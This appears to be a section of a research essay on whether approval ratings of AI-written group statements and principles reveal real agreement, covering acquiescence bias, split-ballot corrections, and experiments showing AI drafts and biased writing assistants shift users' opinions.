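Suitability ratings were slightly lower than agreement ratings for both lists, but the gaps are small next to margins of error of about 0.2. The gap was wider for the principle "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer", which averaged 4.54 for personal agreement and 4.14 for governing. Some people may like long answers without wanting to impose them on everyone else, but only about 15 people rated each principle, so the difference could easily be chance. This is weak evidence that people answer the two questions differently. These principles are also a poor test, because hardly anyone has a reason to object to a chatbot being clear or polite. A statement about asylum or abortion would be a better test.

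Of another 51 people who compared the two lists as wholes, 41 personally preferred the new list and 10 the older one. For governing AI across the US population, 40 chose the new list, 10 chose the older one, and one was undecided. Yet people who rated the principles one at a time had shown no significant preference for either list on personal agreement or suitability. Bell and colleagues conclude that how principles fit together affects whether people approve of them.

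That is plausible, but the rating scale may also have had too little room above "somewhat agree" to distinguish the principles well. All 20 averaged above that point (a rating of 4) for personal agreement.

Another reason, more relevant to the question of rejection, is that the older list was mostly about style, such as giving detailed answers in clear paragraphs. Of the written explanations people gave for their choices, 70 mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and all 70 accompanied a preference for the new list. Someone could strongly agree with every principle on the older list and still reject the list because it contains nothing about false or harmful information, and their ratings of the individual principles would not reveal that objection.

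Bell and colleagues also came unusually close to asking about reasonable rejection. They asked people which list better showed "consensus", defined as something a pluralistic community could reasonably accept even if not every individual endorsed it. Twenty-five people chose the new list, 10 chose the older one, and 16 chose neither. But people were comparing the lists, so they could choose one without finding it acceptable. They also had to guess what a community could accept, though each of them knew much more about what they themselves would refuse.

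No decision depended on these answers. The researchers trained a small model on each list, regardless of which one people preferred, to see how the models would behave. They call their principles candidates and say developers should have the people concerned discuss and ratify them first. They also warn against treating the scores their software uses to select principles as expressions of support, because the people whose views went into the principles never saw them.

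Votes had a more practical use in Collective Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. Bell and colleagues report that participants proposed principles for an AI system and then voted on some of them. The purpose was to train a language model on the result. Because the participants wrote the principles, the project is better evidence about how people vote on one another's suggestions than about how they rate text that a machine has written to please them.

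None of the questions about agreement gave people a way to say that they disagreed but could accept the result, or that they would refuse it:

| Trial | What people rated or chose | Lowest available answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tessler and colleagues, 2024 | Personal agreement with a group statement | Strongly disagree |
| *Generative Social Choice* | How well a summary captured their viewpoint | Very poorly |
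| Bell and colleagues, single principles | Personal agreement, and suitability for governing AI | Strongly disagree |
| Bell and colleagues, whole lists | Which of two lists they preferred | Strong preference for the other list |

### Agreement as the outcome of a fair process

Tessler and colleagues allow that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process, for example when it records a "settled disagreement".

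Suppose a group that is split over Brexit produces this statement: "Some of us think leaving the European Union was a mistake and others think it was right, but we all want the government to publish clear figures on its effects." Everyone can sincerely rate it 6 out of 7, because they think the description is accurate and they want the figures. Nobody has accepted anyone else's position on Brexit, so a government would have no basis for treating the 100 percent approval as support for rejoining or for staying out.

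Some of the trial's results fit this reading. Tessler and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that, in surveys after the discussions, participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. People who feel that way have a reason to endorse the result whatever its content.

Other results suggest that agreement often went further than that. In two thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group opinion expressed their current perspective better than the opinion they had originally written. This result is ambiguous, because participants also reported no change of view in 60 percent of rounds. In at least a quarter of all rounds, then, they must have said that the group's text was a better expression of a view that had not changed. The machine may simply have worded that view better than they had managed to in five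 minutes. In the remaining third of rounds, participants thought that their own paragraph expressed their view better, and it would be most useful to know what they meant by any agreement with the group's text in those rounds.

On the fair-process reading, a high rating is weaker evidence that people share the view in a statement. It may be slightly stronger evidence that they don't reject the statement, since someone who dislikes a text but accepts it as a fair outcome is not rejecting it. A low rating is also less alarming, because the question was about personal agreement, and some people will have answered it literally while being willing to accept the outcome. You can't tell from a rating alone which way someone answered.

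### Critics of consensus as a target

Several critics object to making agreement the goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about the nature of the agreement a consensus-generating machine produces, and about whether it is morally inclusive. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that Volpe also argues that the machine's design departs from Habermas. On this reading, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion and doesn't think deliberation should be organised to produce it.

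Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine narrows what counts as political, simplifies deliberation and gives the human participants a secondary role. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, which also covers the European Union and citizens' assemblies, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) connect the machine with a wider habit of treating political problems as technical ones. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, accepts the statistics of the 2024 study but questions whether the participants were deliberating.

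You could accept most of this and still trust the ratings, because the complaint is mainly about what the process leaves out. The ratings would mean something different if seeking agreement led the machine to play down objections. There is some evidence against the simplest version of that charge, that the statements just follow the majority. Tessler and colleagues used software that places texts on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a position, and estimated how much weight each side had in the group statements. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

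So the criticisms did pull the text towards the minority. But this result only places a statement on a line between two positions, and an objection may not lie on that line. A small landlord might oppose a rent cap because it would bankrupt him. Moving the statement halfway towards "no rent cap" might not solve his problem, even if keeping the cap and exempting small landlords would. The numbers also don't show that people in the minority were satisfied. Checking that would require their own ratings of the final text, especially the lowest ones.

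Another objection is that participants may have rated the process partly on how objective it seemed. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarises a letter by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect this happened. If people trusted the system because they misunderstood its design, such as how it ranks drafts or how its developers tuned the model, their approval partly reflects the machine's supposed neutrality. Cohen and Kugelberg call for more research on this. One test would be to explain to half the participants how the system picks drafts and see whether they rate the same statements lower than the others do.

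People could also be biased against AI-written statements. Tessler and colleagues think that algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust an algorithm's results even when they are better than a human's, could make people sceptical of the machine's impartiality. The 2024 comparison with mediators doesn't show which effect is stronger.

The 2026 paper also contains the builders' fullest defence of their goal. Without naming Volpe or Palomo Hernández, Tessler and colleagues explain that "common ground" is a term from linguistics for what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they hold it as a deep personal belief. A group statement can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and so set the agenda for a later discussion. The outcome may even be what political theorists call meta-consensus, in which people accept a result as legitimate because the process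 was fair, though they don't fully agree with its content. The machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise and then approve or reject, and Tessler and colleagues say the system is not meant to produce binding policies on its own or to force opinions to converge.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the machine replaces politics with consensus. It also answers part of the complaint that a group can't use the system to conclude that its members are irreconcilable, since a statement could say that. In practice, as the same paper notes, the 2024 statements expressed shared values in the first person plural, such as "We believe...", and the machine picked drafts by predicting agreement.

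But the defence fits badly with the question participants answered, "do you personally agree with this statement?" People can accept a statement as a basis for later discussion without personally agreeing with it, so the question is stricter than that purpose requires. It is not strict enough if someone later wants to use the statement as a rule, because people may readily accept something for the sake of a conversation that they would fight if it were about to become law.

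## Experiments on agree/disagree questions

For decades, survey researchers have studied acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever it says. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, count more than a hundred studies that have found it. Someone who would rate both a group statement and its opposite 6 out of 7 raises the approval rate without really supporting the statement, and may even object to it.

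### Why people agree with anything

Saris and colleagues describe three explanations for people's tendency to agree, each with some evidence. The first is that some people agree out of politeness, because they dislike friction and answering "disagree" can feel like contradicting whoever wrote the question. The second is deference. A statement printed on a survey looks like something the researchers believe, and people who feel they have lower social standing than the researchers may go along with it. The third is that agreeing saves effort. People checking a claim tend to look for reasons it is true before reasons it is false, so someone who stops thinking early usually stops at "agree".

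It isn't clear how these explanations apply to a text that people know a machine wrote. Few people worry about offending an algorithm, but disagreeing with a group statement may feel like snubbing the other members whose opinions it draws on. People may also defer to a system they consider neutral. The biggest worry is probably that participants will agree to save effort, because they have to read several drafts of about a hundred words each. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, in *Optimizing Brief Assessments in Research on the Psychology of Aging*, report that people agree regardless of content more often when questions are difficult or come late in a questionnaire.

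### Giving half the sample the opposite statement

You can't detect acquiescence from one person's agreement with one statement, because that person may actually agree with it. Researchers therefore use a split ballot, in which they divide a sample at random and give each half a different version of the question. In a classic example, one half reads that individuals are more responsible than social conditions for crime, and the other half reads that social conditions are more responsible than individuals. Because the halves are random, they should hold much the same opinions. If people answer according to those opinions, the share who agree with one version should match the share who disagree with the other. Any excess agreement is an estimate of acquiescence.

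Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, did this with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. Most of the questions were about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts. For each question, chance decided whether a person saw the original claim ("Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump") or its negation ("Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump"). On 52 of the 53 questions, belief in the original claim looked more common when people expressed it by agreeing than when they expressed it by disagreeing. Some of the gaps in the American surveys were large:

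| Claim | Agreed with the claim | Disagreed with its reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% |
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
| Trump refused to say in the third debate whether he would concede | 53% | 32% |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to get votes counted correctly | 24% | 12% |

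Of these items, the one about accepting defeat is most like a typical group statement, since it concerns what people ought to do. The reversed version was that candidates "need not accept" the result if they narrowly lose. Someone could sincerely think that a candidate should concede but doesn't have to, and so agree with both versions. The 28-point gap may therefore overstate acquiescence.

Hill and Roberts checked for this sort of problem across the whole set. They picked out 35 questions that differed from their reverse by little more than the word "not", and the average bias was slightly larger on these than on the others. Offering people money for correct answers to factual questions didn't remove the bias.

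People who have never heard a rumour have to guess whether it is true, and "true" is an easy guess, whereas a tenant rating a statement about her own rent has less need to guess. Hill and Roberts do not settle how much acquiescence affects measures of what policies people want.

The size of the effect also depends on who answers. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated one of the American surveys in August 2025 with two online panels. The average gap, about 15 points in the original survey, was about 12 points on the panel that Hill and Roberts had used, but only about 5 on a panel with a better record for careful answers. Cruz and colleagues found signs of inattentive and fraudulent respondents on the first panel, and attention checks didn't screen all of them out.

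Most of the Habermas Machine's raters came from a paid online platform that may be one of the better ones. But estimates of acquiescence range from 5 to 15 points for nearly the same questions, so organizers would do better to measure it among their own participants than to use a figure from another study.

### Asking about the thing itself

An item-specific question asks you to rate your health from excellent to bad, rather than asking whether you agree that your health is excellent. Besides avoiding acquiescence, this format spares you from translating your position into a degree of agreement. To answer an agree/disagree question, you have to work out what the statement is about, decide where you stand on that, and then make this translation, which can go wrong. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer imagine a man who disagrees with "I like my wife" because he loves her. Similarly, people who want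 a voting age of 16 and people who want 18 will both disagree with "The voting age should be 17."

In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (2010), Saris, Revilla and colleagues compared the two formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of usually 1,500 to 2,000 people in each of many countries. Everyone answered some questions in one format during the main interview. About an hour later, random subgroups answered questions on the same subjects in other formats.

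From the correlations between all these answers, the researchers estimated the "quality" of each question. This is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences in opinion. The rest comes from random error and from the way people respond to the format. The average estimates were:

| Subject | Countries | Item-specific | Agree/disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How doctors treat patients (two questions) | 14 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.18 to 0.40 |
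| The respondent's job | 10 | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| How much immigration to allow | 23 | 0.76 to 0.89 | 0.44 to 0.51 |
| Whether immigration is good or bad for the country | 23 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.21 to 0.47 |

(The questions about jobs used answers from "not at all true" to "very true" instead of degrees of agreement.)

A third question about doctors, which asked whether they keep the whole truth from their patients, was an exception. Its item-specific version scored only 0.21, lower than one of the agree/disagree versions. Saris and colleagues think people didn't know the answer.

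Adding answer options made agree/disagree questions worse. For questions about the effects of immigration, quality was 0.44 to 0.47 with five options and 0.27 to 0.35 with seven. This raises a slight doubt about the seven-point scale in the Habermas Machine trials, although Tessler and colleagues labelled all seven answers, while the European survey labelled only the two ends.

The gap in the third row of the table is partly due to a difference in what the two versions asked. The item-specific version asked how many immigrants the country should allow, from "many" to "none", while the agree/disagree version asked whether it should allow *more*. Someone who wants the country to let many people in, and thinks it already does, could reasonably disagree that it should allow more.

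A low quality score also doesn't mean that the ratings overstate approval. Saris and colleagues say that the format effects could come from acquiescence, but could equally come from stable personal habits in using the scale. For example, some people take "strongly" to mean that they hold an extreme position, and others that they are very sure of a moderate one. These habits could leave the average about right, but they would still make it hard to identify objectors. If half the variation in ratings has nothing to do with opinion, one person's 3 or 5 is a poor guide to whether that person objects.

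### Studies that found little or no acquiescence

Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, reached a different conclusion with data from the 2012 American National Election Study. They compared the two formats for questions about political efficacy, people's sense that they can understand and influence politics. The item-specific questions were no more reliable than the agree/disagree ones, and no more valid, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. Lelkes and Weiss suggest that either agree/disagree questions don't harm the data or item-specific questions don't cure acquiescence.

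Neither reading settles whether approval rates are too high. Suppose acquiescence moved everyone up by one point on a long scale. Every correlation would stay the same, so correlation-based tests of reliability and validity would miss the shift, but people who had been neutral would now count as approving. Split ballots with reversed statements are better evidence because they compare shares of people directly.

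*Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports, from 160 tests, that acquiescence can badly distort correlations between attitudes and even turn a positive one negative. The size of the bias varied between samples and topics, so Lelkes and Weiss may have picked a topic on which it was mild.

Wessman (2023), in *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, asked 4,444 members of an online panel in Sweden about ten political proposals, such as shrinking the public sector. One random group said how far they agreed with each proposal, another rated it from "very good" to "very bad", and a third answered item-specific questions, such as whether the public sector should increase or decrease. On a scale from 0 to 1, the item-specific answers were 0.15 more favourable than the agree/disagree answers, the opposite of the effect acquiescence should have had.

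The answer scales probably explain much of this. The Swedish agreement scale ran from "agree completely" through "strongly", "partially" and "a little" to "do not agree at all", so four of its five answers expressed some agreement. Someone mildly in favour of higher unemployment benefits might choose "agree a little", which scores 0.25 if the steps are equal. The same person might choose "rise a little" when asked whether benefits should rise or fall, and score 0.75. Wessman acknowledges that the scales differed, and adds that the item-specific questions each had their own screen while the agree/disagree questions appeared in a grid.

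Wessman's other test provides stronger evidence. People in the first two groups also saw reversed versions of two of the proposals on a separate screen, and fewer than 1 percent gave the most favourable answer to both a proposal and its opposite. The test misses anyone who agreed only mildly with both, as someone trying to save effort might. Still, it is decent evidence that people who fully agree with whatever they read are rare among Swedes who volunteer for a survey panel.

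An American study, *Are self-description scales better than agree/disagree scales?* (Timbrook, Smyth and Olson, 2021), also had a problem with unequal scales. It compared an agreement scale with one on which people say how well a statement describes them, from "completely" to "not at all". Schrage (2021), in *Tipping scales*, reports that the study had 1,002 completed postal surveys, about half in each format. For half of the positive statements, such as "I consider myself a leader", average scores were lower on the self-description scale, which is consistent with acquiescence inflating scores on the agreement scale.

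But the difference was even bigger on questions that drew mostly negative answers, and the researchers attribute this to the self-description scale. It has four answers that are at least a little positive and only one that is negative. People who would have chosen "disagree", which scores 2, have to say "not at all", which scores 1. The scale in *Generative Social Choice* is lopsided in much the same way. Ipsos (2022) describes a similar problem in earlier comparisons, where researchers usually gave agreement questions a two-sided scale and item-specific questions a one-sided scale, so they changed both the type of question and the scale.

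Backström, Cernat and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, report what looks like the strongest evidence that acquiescence hardly matters, but by "acquiescence" they mean the effect of listing the favourable answers first. They surveyed 3,175 people in Finland twice, nearly ten days apart on average. Both times, people rated the same ten policy proposals as good or bad, rather than agreeing or disagreeing with them. Acquiescence in this sense and the number of scale points together accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in answers. Someone who calls every proposal good, wherever that answer appears on the list, would not add to this figure.

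Backström and colleagues also attribute 23 percent of the variation to random error, which can lower a very high approval rate. Suppose 95 out of 100 people approve of a statement, and each of the 100 has a 4 percent chance of ticking the wrong side of the scale. About four approvers will look like objectors, but the chance that at least one of the five real objectors will look like an approver is less than one in five. An isolated low rating therefore doesn't prove that someone objects.

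### Who says yes to everything

Acquiescence is harder to deal with if some groups are more prone to yes-saying than others, and older research suggests they are. Cruz and colleagues cite decades of studies in which people with less education acquiesced more, and Hill and Roberts at first seemed to confirm this. But the survey company had coded the education of 14 people as −3105, meaning "none of the above", and the analysis treated that code as a real number. Without those 14 people, the pattern reversed, and people who claimed a postgraduate degree acquiesced most.

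Cruz and colleagues found the same odd pattern when they went back to the original panel, but no link with education on the better panel. They attribute the pattern to some supposed postgraduates who had invented their qualifications and were also answering the other questions carelessly. This is good evidence against the postgraduate result. It is weaker evidence against the older finding, because it comes from one panel and from true-or-false questions about American politics.

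The evidence on culture is more limited. Wessman cites earlier research linking acquiescence to lower income and to living in a country with high corruption or an autocratic government. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence in their Chinese sample than in their American one. They suggest this may be because many of the conspiracy theories were about the United States and so were unfamiliar to people in China. If so, the difference comes more from guessing than from a national habit of agreeing.

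If people agree partly out of deference, those with the most to lose from a statement may also be the most likely to agree with it. Suppose a group discussing evictions includes a landlord, a solicitor and a tenant who left school at 15. The tenant may have the strongest objection to the group's statement but feel the least entitled to disagree. Rating the statement privately on a screen, instead of speaking up in a meeting, should remove some of that pressure, but the tenant may still feel that the people who set up the exercise know better.

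### Correcting an approval rate

If you have answers to both a statement and its reverse, you can estimate how many people are yes-sayers. Suppose a share *a* of people agree with anything, and everyone else answers honestly. Let *t* be the share of the honest people who agree with the statement. The share of everyone who agrees with the statement (*p*) and the share who agree with its reverse (*q*) are then

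$$p = a + (1-a)t \qquad\qquad q = a + (1-a)(1-t)$$

If you add these together, *t* cancels out and leaves 1 + *a*. So

$$a = p + q - 1 \qquad\qquad t = \frac{p-a}{1-a}$$

Suppose 80 percent of one half of the sample agree with a statement and 35 percent of the other half agree with its reverse. Then *a* is 0.80 + 0.35 − 1, or 0.15. Out of every 100 people, 15 are yes-sayers, 65 honestly agree and 20 honestly disagree. Of the 85 who answer honestly, 65 agree, or about 76 percent.

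That takes only four points off the approval rate, but it assumes that the yes-sayers' real opinions divide in the same way as everyone else's, and some yes-sayers may have had no opinion. Hill and Roberts propose averaging *p* with 1 − *q* instead. This gives 72.5 percent, and in the simple model here it amounts to assuming that half the yes-sayers really agree and half really object. Saris and colleagues criticise the similar practice of mixing positive and negative statements in one questionnaire and adding up the scores. This puts yes-sayers near the middle of the scale, and there is no particular reason to think they belong there.

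The choice of assumption matters more, relative to the number of visible objectors, when approval is very high. The table shows how many people out of 100 really object, if 15 of them are yes-sayers:

| What the yes-sayers really think | Approval of 80% | Approval of 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All agree | 20 | 5 |
| They divide like everyone else | 24 | 6 |
| Half agree and half object | 28 | 13 |
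| All object | 35 | 20 |

With 95 of 100 people approving, the number of objectors rises from 5 to only about 6 if the 15 yes-sayers think like the rest. It could be as high as 20, but that isn't likely, since all the yes-sayers would have to oppose something that 80 of the other 85 people support. If just a third of the yes-sayers object, the number of objectors doubles to 10.

The better of the two panels suggests that only 5 percent of people are yes-sayers, and at most 10 percent. If the rate is 5 percent, a random group of five has about a 23 percent chance of including at least one. If it is 15 percent, the chance is about 56 percent. Unanimous approval in a group of that size is therefore a weak guarantee that no one rejects the statement.

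The formula also works only if the two statements are exact opposites and yes-sayers agree equally readily with both. Hill and Roberts say they haven't tested a similar assumption behind their own correction, and they advise researchers to also publish the results for each version separately. Anyone who agrees with neither version, because they habitually say no or tick "neutral", cancels out one yes-sayer in the formula. If many people choose "neutral", *a* can be close to zero even when there are plenty of yes-sayers.

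People also have to read the reverse correctly, and negatives are hard to read. The 2005 paper by Saris and colleagues cites an experiment in which people judging simple statements about numbers made errors on 35 percent of those containing "not" and 2 percent of the others. Suppose nobody is a yes-sayer and 80 percent of people really agree with a statement, but one person in ten overlooks the "not" in its reverse. Then 26 percent will appear to agree with the reverse, and the formula will give 6 percent yes-sayers instead of zero.

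Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With 100 people in each half, the estimate of 15 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points.

### A paragraph has no clean reverse

You can reverse "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" by adding a "not". An AI-written group statement is usually a paragraph that makes several claims. For example:

"We believe young people deserve more of a say in politics. The voting age should stay at 18 for now, but schools should teach everyone how government works, and Parliament should look at the question again in five years."

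The strict logical opposite of this statement is that at least one of its claims is wrong. Anyone with a single quibble would have to agree with that, including people who are happy with the statement as a whole. Reversing every claim instead would produce a text saying that young people don't deserve more of a say, that the voting age should change now, that schools should not teach everyone how government works, and that Parliament should not return to the question. Hardly anyone believes all of that. A person who wants votes at 16 and likes civics lessons might honestly disagree with both texts.

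The calculation fails when some people agree with neither the statement nor its full reverse. Suppose that out of 100 people, 15 are yes-sayers, 55 honestly agree with the statement, 5 honestly agree with the full reverse, and 25 agree with neither. Then *p* is 0.70 and *q* is 0.20, so the formula gives the share of yes-sayers as minus 10 percent.

Asking a language model to write an opposing statement could cause the opposite error. The model would probably write another reasonable-sounding paragraph. A moderate reader might sincerely agree with both statements, and the formula would count that reader as a yes-sayer.

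Organizers could split the paragraph into separate claims and test each one by also asking about its reverse or by using an item-specific question, such as whether the voting age should be lower than 18, exactly 18 or higher. That would show the amount of acquiescence on each claim. It would not give a corrected approval rate for the whole text, because someone can accept every claim and still object to what the paragraph leaves out.

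Cruz and colleagues generally prefer to show people both versions of a claim and ask which is more likely to be true. The equivalent for group statements is a choice between two texts, which people can't make just by agreeing. Acquiescence is therefore unlikely to explain why participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to the human mediators'.

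## Experiments on how a presented draft shapes opinion

A better-worded question can reduce yes-saying, but it can't undo the effect of reading the statement. People rate a group statement after reading about a hundred words that take a position on the issue, so their rating may partly reflect that position rather than the one they would have reached on their own.

Psychologists call this kind of pull anchoring. If you ask people whether a used car is worth more or less than £9,000 and then ask for their own estimate, they will usually name a higher price than people who were first asked about £3,000. Unlike a price, a paragraph also contains reasons, and there is nothing wrong with changing your mind for a good reason, so it's harder to say when the pull of a paragraph is a problem.

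Judging a finished text is also a different task from stating a view. The question "What do you think about votes at 16?" requires you to recall considerations and decide which ones matter. If you are asked "Do you agree with this paragraph?" instead, you can read through it and stop if something looks wrong. You might never think of a point it leaves out, even one you would have started with yourself.

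Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied people writing with an AI tool that suggests the next words as they type. They analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions to them. Writers often started weighing suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas. Topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

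Those suggestions interrupted people mid-thought, and the researchers deliberately made them one-sided. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials wrote their own paragraph before seeing any draft, which should have protected them somewhat from its influence. But they wrote their criticisms in response to a draft, so the draft largely determined which points they addressed.

Several different effects could produce a high rating. Suppose Priya's support for a rent cap is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. She reads a draft that most people would say expresses support of 80, and she approves it.

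| What happened | Her view afterwards | What she thinks her view was before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She accepted a text that misstates her view | 60 | 60 |
| Her view moved towards the text | 80 | 60 |
| Her view moved and she didn't notice | 80 | 80 |

Her approval looks the same whether her view is still 60 or has moved to 80. If it has moved, she agrees with the draft for now, but if it hasn't, she may object once someone acts on the draft.

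### Approving a text that misstates your view

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults for their opinions on three political proposals each. For each one, people rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A mid-2025 version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for them from only their rating, only their reasons or only their own paragraph. People edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and then said whether they would rather use it or their own to explain their opinion to someone.

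Participants edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, and usually changed very little. They preferred the AI's paragraph in 63 percent of cases and their own in 16 percent, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save work. They preferred the AI's paragraph more than half the time even when the model's only input was a number, which meant every reason in the paragraph was a guess.

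Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The researchers left out AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own. They also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various effects of AI assistance, from 0 to 100:

| Effect of using the AI's paragraph | Change in readers' ratings (0–100 scale) | Acceptability to writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
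| Writing seems clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| Writing seems more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Writing seems more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Writer's political opinion seems more extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Most writers did not want to seem more extreme, yet they had approved paragraphs that on average made them seem so. The average shift of 4.5 points is small, about a quarter of a step on a seven-point scale, and would be hard to see in a single paragraph. The shift might also go in a different direction for group statements, since a model writing a statement to satisfy five people with different opinions will probably make some of them seem more moderate than they are. But people will probably still approve a text about their own opinion with hardly any corrections, even if it is slightly off.

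Röttger and colleagues then tested whether warnings would help. They recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them a notice before they edited and again before they chose a paragraph. One version warned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. None of the notices had a reliable effect. Writers who saw no notice edited 23 percent of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 58 percent of the time, and the rates were similar among those who saw one.

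The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people prefer the AI's text. That seems too strong, because the notices described a general tendency. A writer could believe the warning and still not see that the paragraph on the screen was too extreme. A more informative test would show writers where readers had placed each of their two paragraphs on the scale, and then let them edit again.

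In a third experiment, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to fix the problem in the model. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. They then had the model write several paragraphs and used reward models to choose the one that readers would probably place closest to the writer's own paragraph. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in only 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent.

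The change that made the paragraphs more faithful also made them less popular. The more faithful paragraphs made the writers seem less clear, less confident and less knowledgeable, so the writers probably weren't objecting to accuracy. Still, organizers who judged the two versions by approval would have kept the one that exaggerated more.

### Moving towards the text

The writers in those experiments rated their agreement before they saw the AI's paragraph, so the ratings can't show whether the paragraph changed their minds. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, looked for such changes. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that offered to continue their sentences. The researchers had set it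 up, without telling them, to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of the people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

People did most of the writing themselves, accepting no suggested text in 63 percent of their sentences and taking only about 12 percent entirely from the assistant. Those who finished quickly wrote posts that leaned further towards the assistant's side, but there was still a clear difference among people who spent four to six minutes. Few noticed the slant. Even among people who probably disagreed with the assistant, more than half thought its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

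Jakesch and colleagues did not ask people for their opinions before the task, because stating an opinion can make people stick to it. They assigned people to assistants at random, so the comparison between groups is sound, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments involving 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some with an AI assistant that favoured the tests. Afterwards, those who had the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of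 the assistant's suggestions.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people who had given their opinions weeks earlier wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while those of people without one did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, didn't reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

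The first experiment also tested whether the assistant influenced people just by giving them arguments they hadn't thought of. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing alone. The list had a weaker effect than the assistant, which suggests that new information is not the whole explanation. But people may have skimmed the list and paid more attention to the assistant's arguments, which were harder to ignore because they appeared where people were typing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. People might adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or have the one-sided arguments fresh in their minds.

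Someone who rates a group statement is more like the people who read the list, so half a point is probably too high an estimate for group statements. The assistants were also designed to argue for one side, while the Habermas Machine was designed to find common ground. On the other hand, a statement about the voting age usually has to favour some outcome, and people who rate, rank and criticise several drafts engage with them more than they would with a list. The trials' control group doesn't show how large the effect is, because its members never saw a draft.

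An AI's answer can sway people even after they have committed to their own. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer and could change theirs. They changed it 33 percent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. The AI was biased, but people didn't know that, and it was reasonable to give some weight to a system that, as far as they knew, had been trained for the task. It is less clear why anyone should defer to an AI system about what they themselves agree with.

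### Failing to notice a change

In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's choice or opinion for another and see whether the person notices. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with 160 people they met in a park. People rated 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree") on a form attached to a clipboard. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing reversed versions of those statements. For example, someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from mass surveillance of email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

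The researchers asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, after reversing two of them in this way. People corrected only 47 percent of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Three judges, who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings, found that 53 percent of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. People caught more reversals when they held strong opinions, but they still missed nearly a third when their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

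*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar experiment during a Swedish election, in which people detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers.
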